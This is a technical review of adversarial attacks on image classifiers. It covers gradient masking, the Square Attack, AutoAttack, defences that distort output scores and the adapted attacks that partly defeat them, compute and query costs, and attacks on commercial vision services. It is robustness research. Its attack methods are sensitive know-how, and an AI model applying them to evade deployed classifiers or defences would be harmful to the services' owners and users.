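The second case often comes from gradient masking, in which a defence, by design or by accident, makes the network's gradients less useful to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that some defences seem strong because of this. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of useless gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the network contains a step that has no derivative. Stochastic gradients depend on randomness that the network adds at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large for the attack to compute with.

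A defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before the network receives the image is a simple case of the first kind. For the toy image of four grey pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80), suppose the margin is 0.30, and that it falls by 0.20 when the second pixel rounds up to 0.6 and by 0.15 when the third does. The loss now changes only in steps. Raising the second pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 has no effect, because the result still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who estimates the gradient from small changes to the pixels also gets zero.

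Random search with a budget of 0.06 might try 0.56 for the second pixel. This rounds to 0.6 and lowers the margin to 0.10, so the attack keeps the change. The same change to the third pixel lowers the margin to −0.05, and the label flips. The search only checks which of two steps is lower, so the slope of each step doesn't matter.

A change must still be large enough to reach the next rounded value. With a budget of 0.04, no allowed change would alter any rounded value, and the classifier would be truly robust on this image. In intermediate cases, the loss falls only after several changes are combined. Random search can get stuck there because it rejects a change that leaves the loss the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their attack as unaffected by gradient masking. This is right when gradients are misleading, but too strong when the loss is flat over a wide area.

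The scale of the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, can by itself make gradients vanish. If the correct class has a logit 110 above all the others, each other class gets a probability of at most $e^{-110}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero. Dividing all the logits by 10 cuts the gap to 11 and restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved little until they rescaled the logits.

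### The Square Attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 defences

In 2020, masked gradients were a strong reason to use search attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They limited the attacker's changes in $l_2$ norm instead, a setting in which masked gradients were already known to weaken PGD on this network. The Square Attack, SignHunter and Bandits, which estimates gradients, each had 10,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

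| $l_2$ budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 runs | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, the network appears robust on about two images in three after one run of PGD, about one in three after 100 random restarts, and almost none under the Square Attack. The large gain from restarts is a warning that PGD may be overestimating robustness, since Mądry and colleagues' many restarts under an $l_\infty$ budget had all ended with almost the same loss.

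SignHunter fails for a different reason. Under an $l_2$ budget, it considers only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a perturbation of length 2.5 spread evenly changes each pixel by $2.5/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.09, far less than the 0.3 that the network was trained against. The Square Attack can concentrate the same budget in a few places. Neither attack follows a gradient, so the Square Attack's lead over SignHunter in this table comes from which perturbations it considers.

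Under the $l_\infty$ budget of 0.3, for which the defences were designed, the Square Attack's results were much closer to those of other attacks. Many researchers had already attacked these networks, mostly with gradients and with no limit on computation. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the Square Attack lowered the best known robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%. On Mądry and colleagues' network it lowered accuracy to 88.25%, slightly above the record low of 88.13%, a difference of 12 images in the MNIST test set of 10,000. These results show that search can match good gradient attacks on these networks, but they took up to 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries for an image on which every attempt failed.

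Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two defences that other researchers had already broken. Logit squeezing penalises a network during training for producing large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises it for giving different images very different logits. Training can reduce both penalties by flattening the network's output, without moving the boundaries between classes. Researchers had needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD to expose this.

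| Defence and dataset | PGD, 1 run | PGD with restarts | Bandits | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 7.2% |

With 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, PGD did better than the Square Attack in three of the four cases, so its gradients were poor but still of some use. The Square Attack's practical advantage was that one run of at most 20,000 queries gave roughly the right answer, whereas a researcher who had no reason to suspect masking would have been unlikely to try 10,000 restarts of PGD.

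### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein applied this lesson in a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. The first two are versions of PGD, the third is a gradient attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth is the Square Attack.

The PGD versions remove two common causes of failure. Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size, and a bad choice can make a weak network look strong. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. One of the two versions also replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic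 form, this loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 12, 9 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is (9 − 12)/(12 − 2) = −3/10. If a defence multiplies the logits by 10, the loss becomes −30/100, which is the same. Across 43 defended networks, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to this loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

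Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind. The leaderboard limits $l_\infty$ perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers can also submit stronger attacks, but these don't always lower accuracy much. Adding another gradient attack lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model of early 2021 only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

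AutoAttack includes the Square Attack to catch what the gradient attacks miss, but the leaderboard gives only the combined result, not how often this happens. The clearest comparison is on MNIST, where Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the Square Attack outperformed AutoAttack's three gradient attacks on all nine models tested. For each gradient attack, it must therefore have succeeded on some images where that attack failed, but it may not have succeeded on any where all three failed.

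The Square Attack probably adds less on RobustBench than it would elsewhere, because the rules exclude the classifiers it would be most useful against. Entrants must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and classify without running an optimisation loop. The rounding defence described above would be ineligible. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules mostly obstruct standard attacks without making the network much more robust, and that nobody has a reliable standard test for them. When gradients are zero, an evaluator must use attacks that don't need gradients, which they consider less effective than gradient attacks are on ordinary networks.

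### Where gradients are informative

Results on recent ImageNet models support that judgement. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran black-box attacks on models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 5,000 images and a budget of 4/255. The table gives success rates for five of the models. SignFlip, which uses only predicted labels, was the next-best black-box attack in this comparison on all five.

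| Defended network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

The Square Attack succeeded on only about a third as many images as AutoAttack, or two fifths as many on the ResNet-18. AutoAttack has an advantage because it includes a Square Attack, but the gap is far too large for that to explain much of it. On the ResNet-50, gradients must account for most of the 28-point difference. For the same architecture, Djilani and colleagues report that adversarial training cut the Square Attack's success rate from 79.04% to about 16%. Adversarial training with PGD evidently protects against search attacks too, even though the network never trained on perturbations made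 of squares.

The ranking of networks is also similar for both kinds of attack. Swin-L is much more robust than ResNet-18 to AutoAttack and to the Square Attack. The Square Attack's success rates on the largest models are too close to rank them, ranging from 8.56% to 8.90% on four networks of different sizes and designs. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a reasonable guide to black-box robustness.

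The Square Attack's lead over other black-box attacks depends on which substitute networks the attacker has. Transfer attacks did very badly when the substitutes were undefended. With undefended substitutes, BASES, which combines several networks and uses queries to adjust the weight given to each, fooled Swin-L on 1.26% of images. With defended networks among the substitutes, it reached 12.55%, more than the Square Attack's 8.65%. BASES computes its perturbations from the substitutes' gradients, and the defended substitutes resembled the target.

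Gradient attacks are expected to beat search attacks, and evaluators can use this as a check. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones as a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a stronger attack should not greatly lower the accuracy of a truly robust model. The MNIST network under an $l_2$ budget fails both tests. Passing them is weaker evidence than failing them, since PGD can beat the Square Attack on a network where both miss most adversarial examples.

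### Defences that distort the scores

Random search doesn't need gradients, but it does need to compare scores correctly. The owner of a classifier can interfere with these comparisons by changing the scores just before returning them, while keeping the winning class on top. Accuracy stays the same, and so do the adversarial examples, since the network hasn't changed. An attacker who finds one will still see the wrong label. Much like gradient masking against PGD, this defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

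An early version, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the loss appear to rise over stretches where it is really falling. An attacker who suspects this can reverse direction whenever progress stalls. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) added such reversals to the Square Attack, and its success rate against AAA on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 45.80% to 81.42%. Three defences published in 2026 are meant to leave no pattern so easy to exploit.

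Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. This changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two classes $i$ and $j$ from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^m$, which is above 1 whenever the original ratio is. The classes therefore keep their order, but the margin the attacker measures changes. Suppose the current image has a true logit margin of 2.0 and the defence draws $m = 1$, so the attacker measures 2.0. A better candidate with a true margin of 1.5 might be scaled by $m = 4$ and measure 6.0, so the attack rejects it. A worse one with a true margin of 3.0 might be scaled by $m = 0.6$ and measure 1.8, so the attack accepts it. Later candidates then have to beat 1.8, even though the accepted image's true margin is 3.0.

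Dashtbani and colleagues gave the Square Attack 10,000 queries and an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.05. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, its success rate on the ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 59.85% with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.05% with multipliers up to 1,000. On all 10,000 test images, the rates were 69.3% and 53.0%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the wider range reduced the success rate from 100% to 48.52%, and successful attacks took 14 queries on average.

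That low average suggests that random scaling disrupts the slow accumulation of small gains but can do little when the stripes or the first large squares are enough to fool the classifier. The attacker always recognises success, because a negative margin stays negative when multiplied by a positive number. On an undefended ResNet-50 with this budget, half of the attacks succeed by the eleventh query. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.1, the Square Attack succeeded on 86.91% of the ImageNet images even with the wider range.

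The defense makes the classifier's confidence scores less reliable. About 95% of the multipliers between 0.5 and 10 are above 1, so the defended classifier's confidence is usually too high. Expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and to 4.5% with the wider range. Dashtbani and colleagues advise caution where people rely on the confidence scores, as in medicine.

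*Dashed Line Defense* uses a fixed rule instead of a random one. It divides the possible margins into intervals, each 6 logits long in the experiments. For a true margin $L$ in an interval that starts at $b$, it returns one of two values:

$$b + 1.8 + 0.7\,(L - b) \quad \text{or} \quad b + 1.8 - 0.3\,(L - b).$$

The value on the left rises with the true margin and the one on the right falls. Which of them the attacker gets depends on narrow alternating bands of $L$, so a small change in the image can switch from one to the other. In the interval from 0 to 6, a search might go like this:

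| True margin | Returned margin | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (current image) | 5.37 | |
| 5.0 | 0.30 | accepts a small improvement |
| 4.0 | 0.60 | rejects a large improvement |
| 5.9 | 0.03 | accepts a worse image |

After the second row, the defence would return more than 0.30 for every image with a true margin between 0 and 5.0. The attack can then make real progress only if a single step takes the true margin below zero. For a randomised version of the defence, *Dashed Line Defense* proves that the attack is exponentially unlikely to succeed if no single step changes the margin by more than a small amount and the search starts with a margin of at least 6. If each step changed the margin by at most 0.5, the chance of success would be below 0.05%, even with unlimited queries.

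In practice the Square Attack did much better than that, presumably because large squares can change the margin a lot and some images start close to the boundary. With 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05, it fooled a defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 98.4% for the undefended network. The defense doesn't change the labels, but the margin it returns can be off by up to 6 logits. With two classes, a true margin of 4.0 means 98% confidence, while the returned margin of 0.60 means 65%.

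The third defence, which Javeri and colleagues call gradient confusion, uses backpropagation to mislead attackers who don't use it. For each query, it computes how the logits depend on the image, then looks for probabilities to return that are close to the true ones but whose margin would have a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true gradient. They prove that, for a very small random step, the true and returned losses change in opposite directions with probability at least $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. At 90 degrees, the returned loss would be no better than chance at showing whether a step helps.

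On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle during a Square Attack stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees, which corresponds to a wrong answer for roughly one step in seven. Yet with 1,000 queries, the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 fell from 99.38% to 30.71%. Under the $l_2$ budget, it fell from 87.76% to 4.15%. The theorem is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect, because squares are not very small steps.

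Gradient confusion distorts the scores more than two other defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to all the probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. Gradient confusion is supposed to keep this sum below 0.5, but it rescales the probabilities afterwards and sometimes adjusts them to restore the label, which may explain the excess. Computing the gradients also makes each answer take about 15% longer.

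### Whether adapted attacks recover

All three papers tested versions of the Square Attack adapted to the defences, because a defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it offers limited protection. The networks and query limits differ, so the table does not rank the defences.

| Defence | Network and dataset | No defence | Defence, standard attack | Defence, strongest adapted attack reported |
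|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 59.9% | 74.1% |
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Gradient confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

Against Random Logit Scaling, the adapted attack submits the same image several times and averages the outputs. With 10 repeats, it succeeded on 55.48% of images for the narrower range of multipliers and 42.53% for the wider one, in a test limited to 1,000 steps. With 25 to 100 repeats, it succeeded on between 62% and 76% across the ranges tested. Averaging therefore restores much of the success that the attack loses to the defence, but it requires many more queries per step. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries could cancel the randomness.

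The adapted attack used to test Dashed Line Defense was weak. It used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a local optimum and does so less often as the search goes on. Against the undefended WideResNet-50, this version succeeded on only 41.9% of images, compared with 98.4% for the standard attack. Adding the defence lowered its success rate by less than three points, to 39.1%. Simulated annealing is therefore a poor way to run the Square Attack, and the test doesn't show how the defence would fare against a better adaptation. Reversing direction, which had worked against AAA, gained almost nothing against Dashed Line Defense.

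Javeri and colleagues tried both averaging and reversal against gradient confusion, and neither did better than the standard attack. This is unsurprising, because gradient confusion always returns the same output for the same image, so averaging only wastes queries, and the reversals were designed for AAA. On the same transformer, AAA held the standard Square Attack to 26.74%, better than gradient confusion did, but reversals raised that to 40.53%. Nobody has yet published an attack designed specifically for gradient confusion, so its resistance to a well-informed attacker is unknown.

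All three defences return the true label, so they do nothing against label-only attacks, as both Dashtbani et al. and *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledge. An attacker who distrusts the scores can use only the labels, but will usually need far more queries.

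## What search costs compared with backpropagation

Papers on black-box attacks usually report the number of queries, because an outsider has to query the network to attack it. But a query count gives little idea of how much computation an attack needs or how long it takes. Computation is easier to compare in forward-pass equivalents, the number of forward passes through the network that would take as much arithmetic as the attack. Running time also depends on the graphics card (GPU) and how many images it can process at once.

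These measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues timed DeCoWA, a transfer attack, at 536 seconds per ImageNet picture, even though it made no queries. Auto-PGD, with full access to the target, took 2.5 seconds.

### What a gradient costs

Most of the arithmetic in a network's forward pass goes into multiplying each layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass computes two products of about the same size for each layer. One gives the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs. The other gives the slope with respect to the weights, which training uses to adjust them. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) likewise counts one convolution forward and two backward for a convolutional layer. A backward pass therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and a complete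 gradient takes about as much as three, because the forward pass has to come first.

An attacker changes the picture and leaves the weights alone, so the backward pass can skip the slopes with respect to the weights. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) calculates how much computation this saves in networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. The forces on the atoms are slopes of the energy with respect to the atoms' positions, so the calculation has the same form as one for pixels. Without the weight slopes, the backward pass in a simple network of fully connected layers takes only about as much computation as the forward pass. In a transformer it takes between one and two times as much as the forward pass, because transformers also multiply internal values by each other, and both factors need slopes.

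A 50-step gradient attack therefore takes about as much computation as 100 to 150 forward passes. The actual running time can be longer than this estimate implies. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) reports that backpropagation through a very small classifier of handwritten digits took 4.4 times the base running time.

Even so, a gradient gives a lot of information for the computing it takes. It gives the slope for all 150,528 values of a 224×224-pixel colour image. Measuring the same slopes by changing one value slightly at a time would take 150,529 queries, about 50,000 times as much computing. The Square Attack, by contrast, uses only whether the margin fell, which is at most one bit of information per query.

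### How the number of pixels slows a search

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) analyses methods that work without access to the gradient, estimating it from a single random nudge per step. It proves that these methods usually need at most $n$ times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where $n$ is the number of variables.

The factor $n$ comes from noise. If the nudge is tiny, the estimate $\hat{g}$ equals the true gradient on average, but any single estimate is far too long:

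$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}\|_2^2 \le (n+4)\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2.$$

The typical gradient estimate can be about 55 times as long as the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 388 times as long for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image. Nearly all of the extra length is in useless directions, so the method has to take much shorter steps and therefore needs many more of them.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that no cleverer method can avoid the penalty in general. They studied functions that the optimiser can observe only through random samples. After $k$ steps, the remaining error is, up to constant factors,

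$$\frac{RG}{\sqrt{k}} \ \text{ with gradients}, \qquad \frac{RG\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{k}} \ \text{ with pairs of function values},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the region to search and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. Getting the error down to a given level therefore takes $n$ times as many steps without gradients. If the optimiser sees only one noisy value per sample instead of two, the number of steps can grow with $n^2$.

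Testing many directions before each step saves no queries, but it can save a lot of time because a GPU can evaluate the directions together. With $m$ directions per step, the factor $\sqrt{n}$ becomes $\sqrt{1 + n/m}$, so the number of steps is proportional to $1 + n/m$ and the total number of directions to $m + n$. On an ImageNet picture, testing 1,000 directions per step instead of one cuts the number of steps by a factor of almost 1,000 but leaves the total number of directions nearly unchanged.

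Duchi and colleagues add that the two approaches would take the same amount of computation if each entry of the gradient took as much as one function value. Backpropagation takes far less than this, so when it arrived in general form in the early 1980s, it seemed to remove the last argument for gradient-free methods, as Nesterov recounts. Interest in these methods revived partly because some old software returns only function values and is too costly or impossible to modify. An attacker faces much the same problem with a commercial classifier.

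These bounds are poor predictors of how many queries an attack will need. They describe the worst case, and the main results are for convex functions, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. They also concern getting close to a minimum, whereas an attack only has to push the margin below zero. If a gradient attack took ten steps and the full factor of $n$ applied, a search would need about 1.5 million steps on an ImageNet picture, but the Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50.

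### Why the gap is often much smaller

The search needs few queries partly because the undefended networks in these tests are easy to fool. At a budget of 0.05, many different perturbations work, and the search can stop at the first one it finds. Harder tasks take many more queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that reducing the budget to 4/255 raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 ninefold, to 652. Requiring a particular wrong label on Inception v3 raised the average about 23-fold.

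Structured updates help too, because they avoid most of the 150,528 dimensions. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested how much of the space an attack really needs. They described each perturbation as a sum of waves, as the JPEG image format does, and allowed only the slow waves that make broad, smooth patterns. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 2,352 dimensions. They then ran a gradient attack with this restriction:

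| Dimensions available | Success rate | Mean squared change, relative to the full space |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (full space) | 100.0% | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100.0% | 2.5 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

An attacker can thus ignore more than 98% of the dimensions and still fool the network every time, though with a somewhat larger perturbation. When Guo and colleagues applied the same restriction to two black-box attacks, one needed half as many queries and the other about a quarter as many. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the 64-fold reduction in dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine how many queries an attack needs.

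Wang and colleagues' GreedyPixel attack tests pixels one at a time instead of making large updates. They ran it with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on images of three sizes, and set the query limit high enough for it to succeed almost every time.

| Picture | Values | Average queries | Seconds per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,997 | 1.8 | 100.0% |
| 64 × 64, ImageNet | 12,288 | 3,259 | 5.5 | 100.0% |
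| 224 × 224, ImageNet | 150,528 | 23,003 | 47.1 | 99.9% |

Between the two ImageNet sizes, the number of values grows about twelvefold and the number of queries sevenfold, so a pixel-by-pixel search needs more queries at higher resolution, though fewer per value. At the largest size, GreedyPixel needed about 35 times as many queries as the Square Attack, which averaged 652 on a ResNet-50 with the same budget. That average leaves out failures, but counting each of them as 10,000 queries would raise it only to about 680. GreedyPixel's perturbations are also designed to be hard to see, so the extra queries are not all wasted.

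### Seventy-three queries and fifty gradient steps

The comparison is not like for like, but the Square Attack's average of 73 queries takes less computation than a 50-step gradient attack, which is equivalent to 150 forward passes. Half of the successful Square Attack runs took no more than 11 queries, about as much computation as four gradient steps.

The Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes. A standard BIM attack runs for a fixed number of steps, even if the label changes at the second step. The remaining steps make the classifier more wrong, which doesn't help an attacker who only wants an error but may help one who wants the perturbation to fool other networks. A gradient attack that stopped early would need far fewer than 150 forward-pass equivalents. Guo and colleagues reported that white-box attacks on an ImageNet ResNet can take as few as 10 gradients, or about 30 forward-pass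 equivalents. They wrote that black-box attacks at the time usually took 10,000 to 100,000 queries, so the Square Attack closed most of the gap between black-box and white-box attacks.

The perturbation budgets also differ. The average of 73 queries is for a budget of 0.05, while Menn and colleagues ran their 50 steps of BIM on ImageNet with a budget of 0.02. Each step moved a pixel value by 0.0008, so 50 steps could move it by at most 0.04, less than a budget of 0.05 allows. At a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, the Square Attack's average of 652 queries takes more than four times as much computation as the BIM run.

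A fair comparison would give both attacks the same network, images and budget, let each stop at the first error, and count failures. On an undefended network, the gradient attack would probably need less computation, but by a factor far below the theoretical worst case of 150,528.

### The bill for averaging thousands of perturbations

The experiment by Menn and colleagues multiplies this computation, because each averaged perturbation combines thousands of attacks on the same picture. They attacked 270 networks. For BIM, they made ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each network, which gives 2,700 runs. The search attacks are already random, so the researchers repeated them on the unaltered picture, 100 times per network for the Square Attack and 10 times for the one-pixel attack.

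| Attack | Runs per picture | Forward-pass equivalents per run | Total per picture | Reported time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 50 steps | 2,700 | about 150 | about 405,000 | none |
| Square Attack | 27,000 | unknown | unknown | about 5 hours, RTX 3090 |
| One-pixel attack | 2,700 | up to 80,000 | up to 216 million | about 80 hours, V100 |

The one-pixel figure comes from a population of 200 candidates over 400 iterations. Despite its name, the attack changed three pixels in this experiment. If every run used all 400 iterations, the one-pixel attack took on average more than 500 times as much computing as BIM. Menn and colleagues don't say whether runs stopped early, so 216 million is an upper estimate.

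The reported times average about 0.7 seconds per Square Attack run and 107 seconds per one-pixel run. This 160-fold difference is only a rough guide to the algorithms' relative speed, because the attacks ran on different GPUs, an RTX 3090 and a V100. If the one-pixel runs had all gone to full length, they would have processed about 750 images a second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds.

The number of queries in the Square Attack runs is harder to estimate because Menn and colleagues give no query limit. If the runs had averaged 73 queries, as on the undefended ResNet-50, the total would be about 2 million forward passes per picture. That is five times the BIM total, because the average used ten times as many Square Attack runs, each of which would have needed half as much computation as a BIM run. The true number may well be higher, since the researchers started from an unchanged picture instead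 of stripes and the 270 networks include many designs.

Gradient attacks can also take a lot of computation. Menn and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the perturbation against the loss. At 1,000 iterations per run, it takes about 8.1 million forward-pass equivalents per picture, twenty times as many as BIM. They also used DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and needs a separate backward pass for each class it considers. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and up to 50 iterations, 2,700 runs could have taken 270 million forward-pass equivalents, more than the one-pixel attack. They considered only the ten highest-scoring classes, which cut the time a hundredfold.

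Computing time limited the evidence from the search attacks. Menn and colleagues averaged BIM perturbations for 200 ImageNet pictures, but Square Attack perturbations for only 40 and one-pixel perturbations for only 10. At the reported speeds, the 40 pictures took about 200 GPU-hours and the 10 pictures about 800. Averaging as many one-pixel runs per picture as Square Attack runs would have taken about 800 hours for a single picture.

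### Timings on the same GPU

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of different hardware by timing a range of attacks on one type of GPU, an A100. The table shows their results for an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. GFCS and SQBA combine queries with gradients from a substitute network.

| Attack | Access to the target | Average queries | Success rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
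| Auto-PGD | weights | – | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack | weights | – | 100.0% | 2.6 |
| GreedyPixel, limit 400,000 | scores | 23,003 | 99.9% | 47.1 |
| GreedyPixel, limit 20,000 | scores | 13,152 | 60.0% | 26.1 |
| SQBA | scores | 15,538 | 21.6% | 101.4 |
| GFCS | scores | 12,217 | 42.2% | 259.1 |
| DeCoWA | none | 0 | 8.0% | 536.3 |

Auto-PGD and GreedyPixel with the higher limit are the easiest to compare because both succeeded on 99.9% of images. GreedyPixel took 19 times as long. On CIFAR-10, both succeeded every time and their times were nearly equal, at 1.7 seconds for Auto-PGD and 1.8 for GreedyPixel. AutoAttack takes only slightly longer than Auto-PGD here because its first attack fools the classifier on almost every image, so few images remain for the other three attacks.

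With the lower limit, GreedyPixel made slightly more queries than GFCS but finished in a tenth of the time. It tests the eight possible changes to a pixel in parallel, whereas the other attacks query one image at a time. GreedyPixel had the same advantage when the attacks could change pixels by any amount. It took 2.0 seconds per image, while BruSLe, the sparse attack by Vo and colleagues, took 7.2 seconds with a similar number of queries.

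Wang and colleagues did not time the Square Attack. BruSLe took about 8 milliseconds per query, and at that rate the Square Attack's 652 queries would take about 5 seconds, twice as long as Auto-PGD. This rough estimate suggests that a well-designed search can come fairly close to a gradient attack in running time on an undefended network.

### Who pays

For an evaluator who holds the weights, a search query is just a forward pass, so computing time is the only limit. Running thousands of queries may take little compute, and it can help check whether misleading gradients are weakening the other attacks. Menn and colleagues were also in this position, since they had downloaded their ImageNet networks and could run them as often as their GPUs allowed.

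An outsider depends on the classifier's owner, who can charge for each query, limit the number of queries, or block an account that sends a long series of nearly identical pictures. Suppose a service charged one dollar per 1,000 images. Whether or not the queries ran in parallel, an attack of 73 queries would cost about 7 cents, a full one-pixel search of 80,000 queries would cost 80 dollars, and the 216 million forward passes behind one averaged perturbation would cost 216,000 dollars.

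Attacks on real services have therefore used few queries. Guo and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision with about 1,000. Wang and colleagues limited their GreedyPixel attack to 400 queries per image against the same service and Amazon's Rekognition, and gave query blocking as a reason not to keep raising the limit until an attack succeeds. GreedyPixel lowered the score of the correct class, sometimes to zero, which is a weaker result than a wrong label.

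An outsider with a good GPU may therefore accept far more computing to make fewer queries. GreedyPixel and the RIBA attack by Krone and colleagues both do this by running backpropagation on the attacker's own network. An evaluator has little reason to save queries this way, because computing the true gradient takes only about as much computation as three queries.

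## The experiment that averaged thousands of perturbations

The perturbation from a single attack usually looks like noise to people. Menn and colleagues suspected that it contains features people would recognise, such as a car's tyre or a cock's crest. They averaged thousands of perturbations of the same picture to make these features visible.

They reason that because people label photographs by what they can see, a network that reproduces those labels well must rely at least partly on features people can identify. A perturbation that fools the network therefore probably alters some of those features. Noise could hide the alterations, because most attacks follow noisy gradients. The features in a perturbation may also be incomplete, since each network has learned only some of them and an attack affects only those. For example, one network's perturbation might contain part of a shark's fin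 and another's part of the tail.

This argument isn't conclusive, because a network that relies partly on recognisable features also relies partly on others, and an attack might work mainly through the others. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, called recognisable information "the key conspirator" behind wrong predictions. By 2023, Menn and colleagues granted that their findings do not rule out other causes.

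### Why averaging removes noise

For the gradient attacks, Menn and colleagues computed the averaged perturbation $\bar{\delta}$ of a picture $x$ as

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{2700} \sum_{i=1}^{270} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \delta_i(x + z_{ij}).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attack produces on network $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is small random noise added to the picture before the attack. The attack runs on ten noisy copies of the picture for each of the 270 networks, so the average combines 2,700 perturbations. The experiment uses noisy copies because averaging over the 270 networks alone gave a fainter result.

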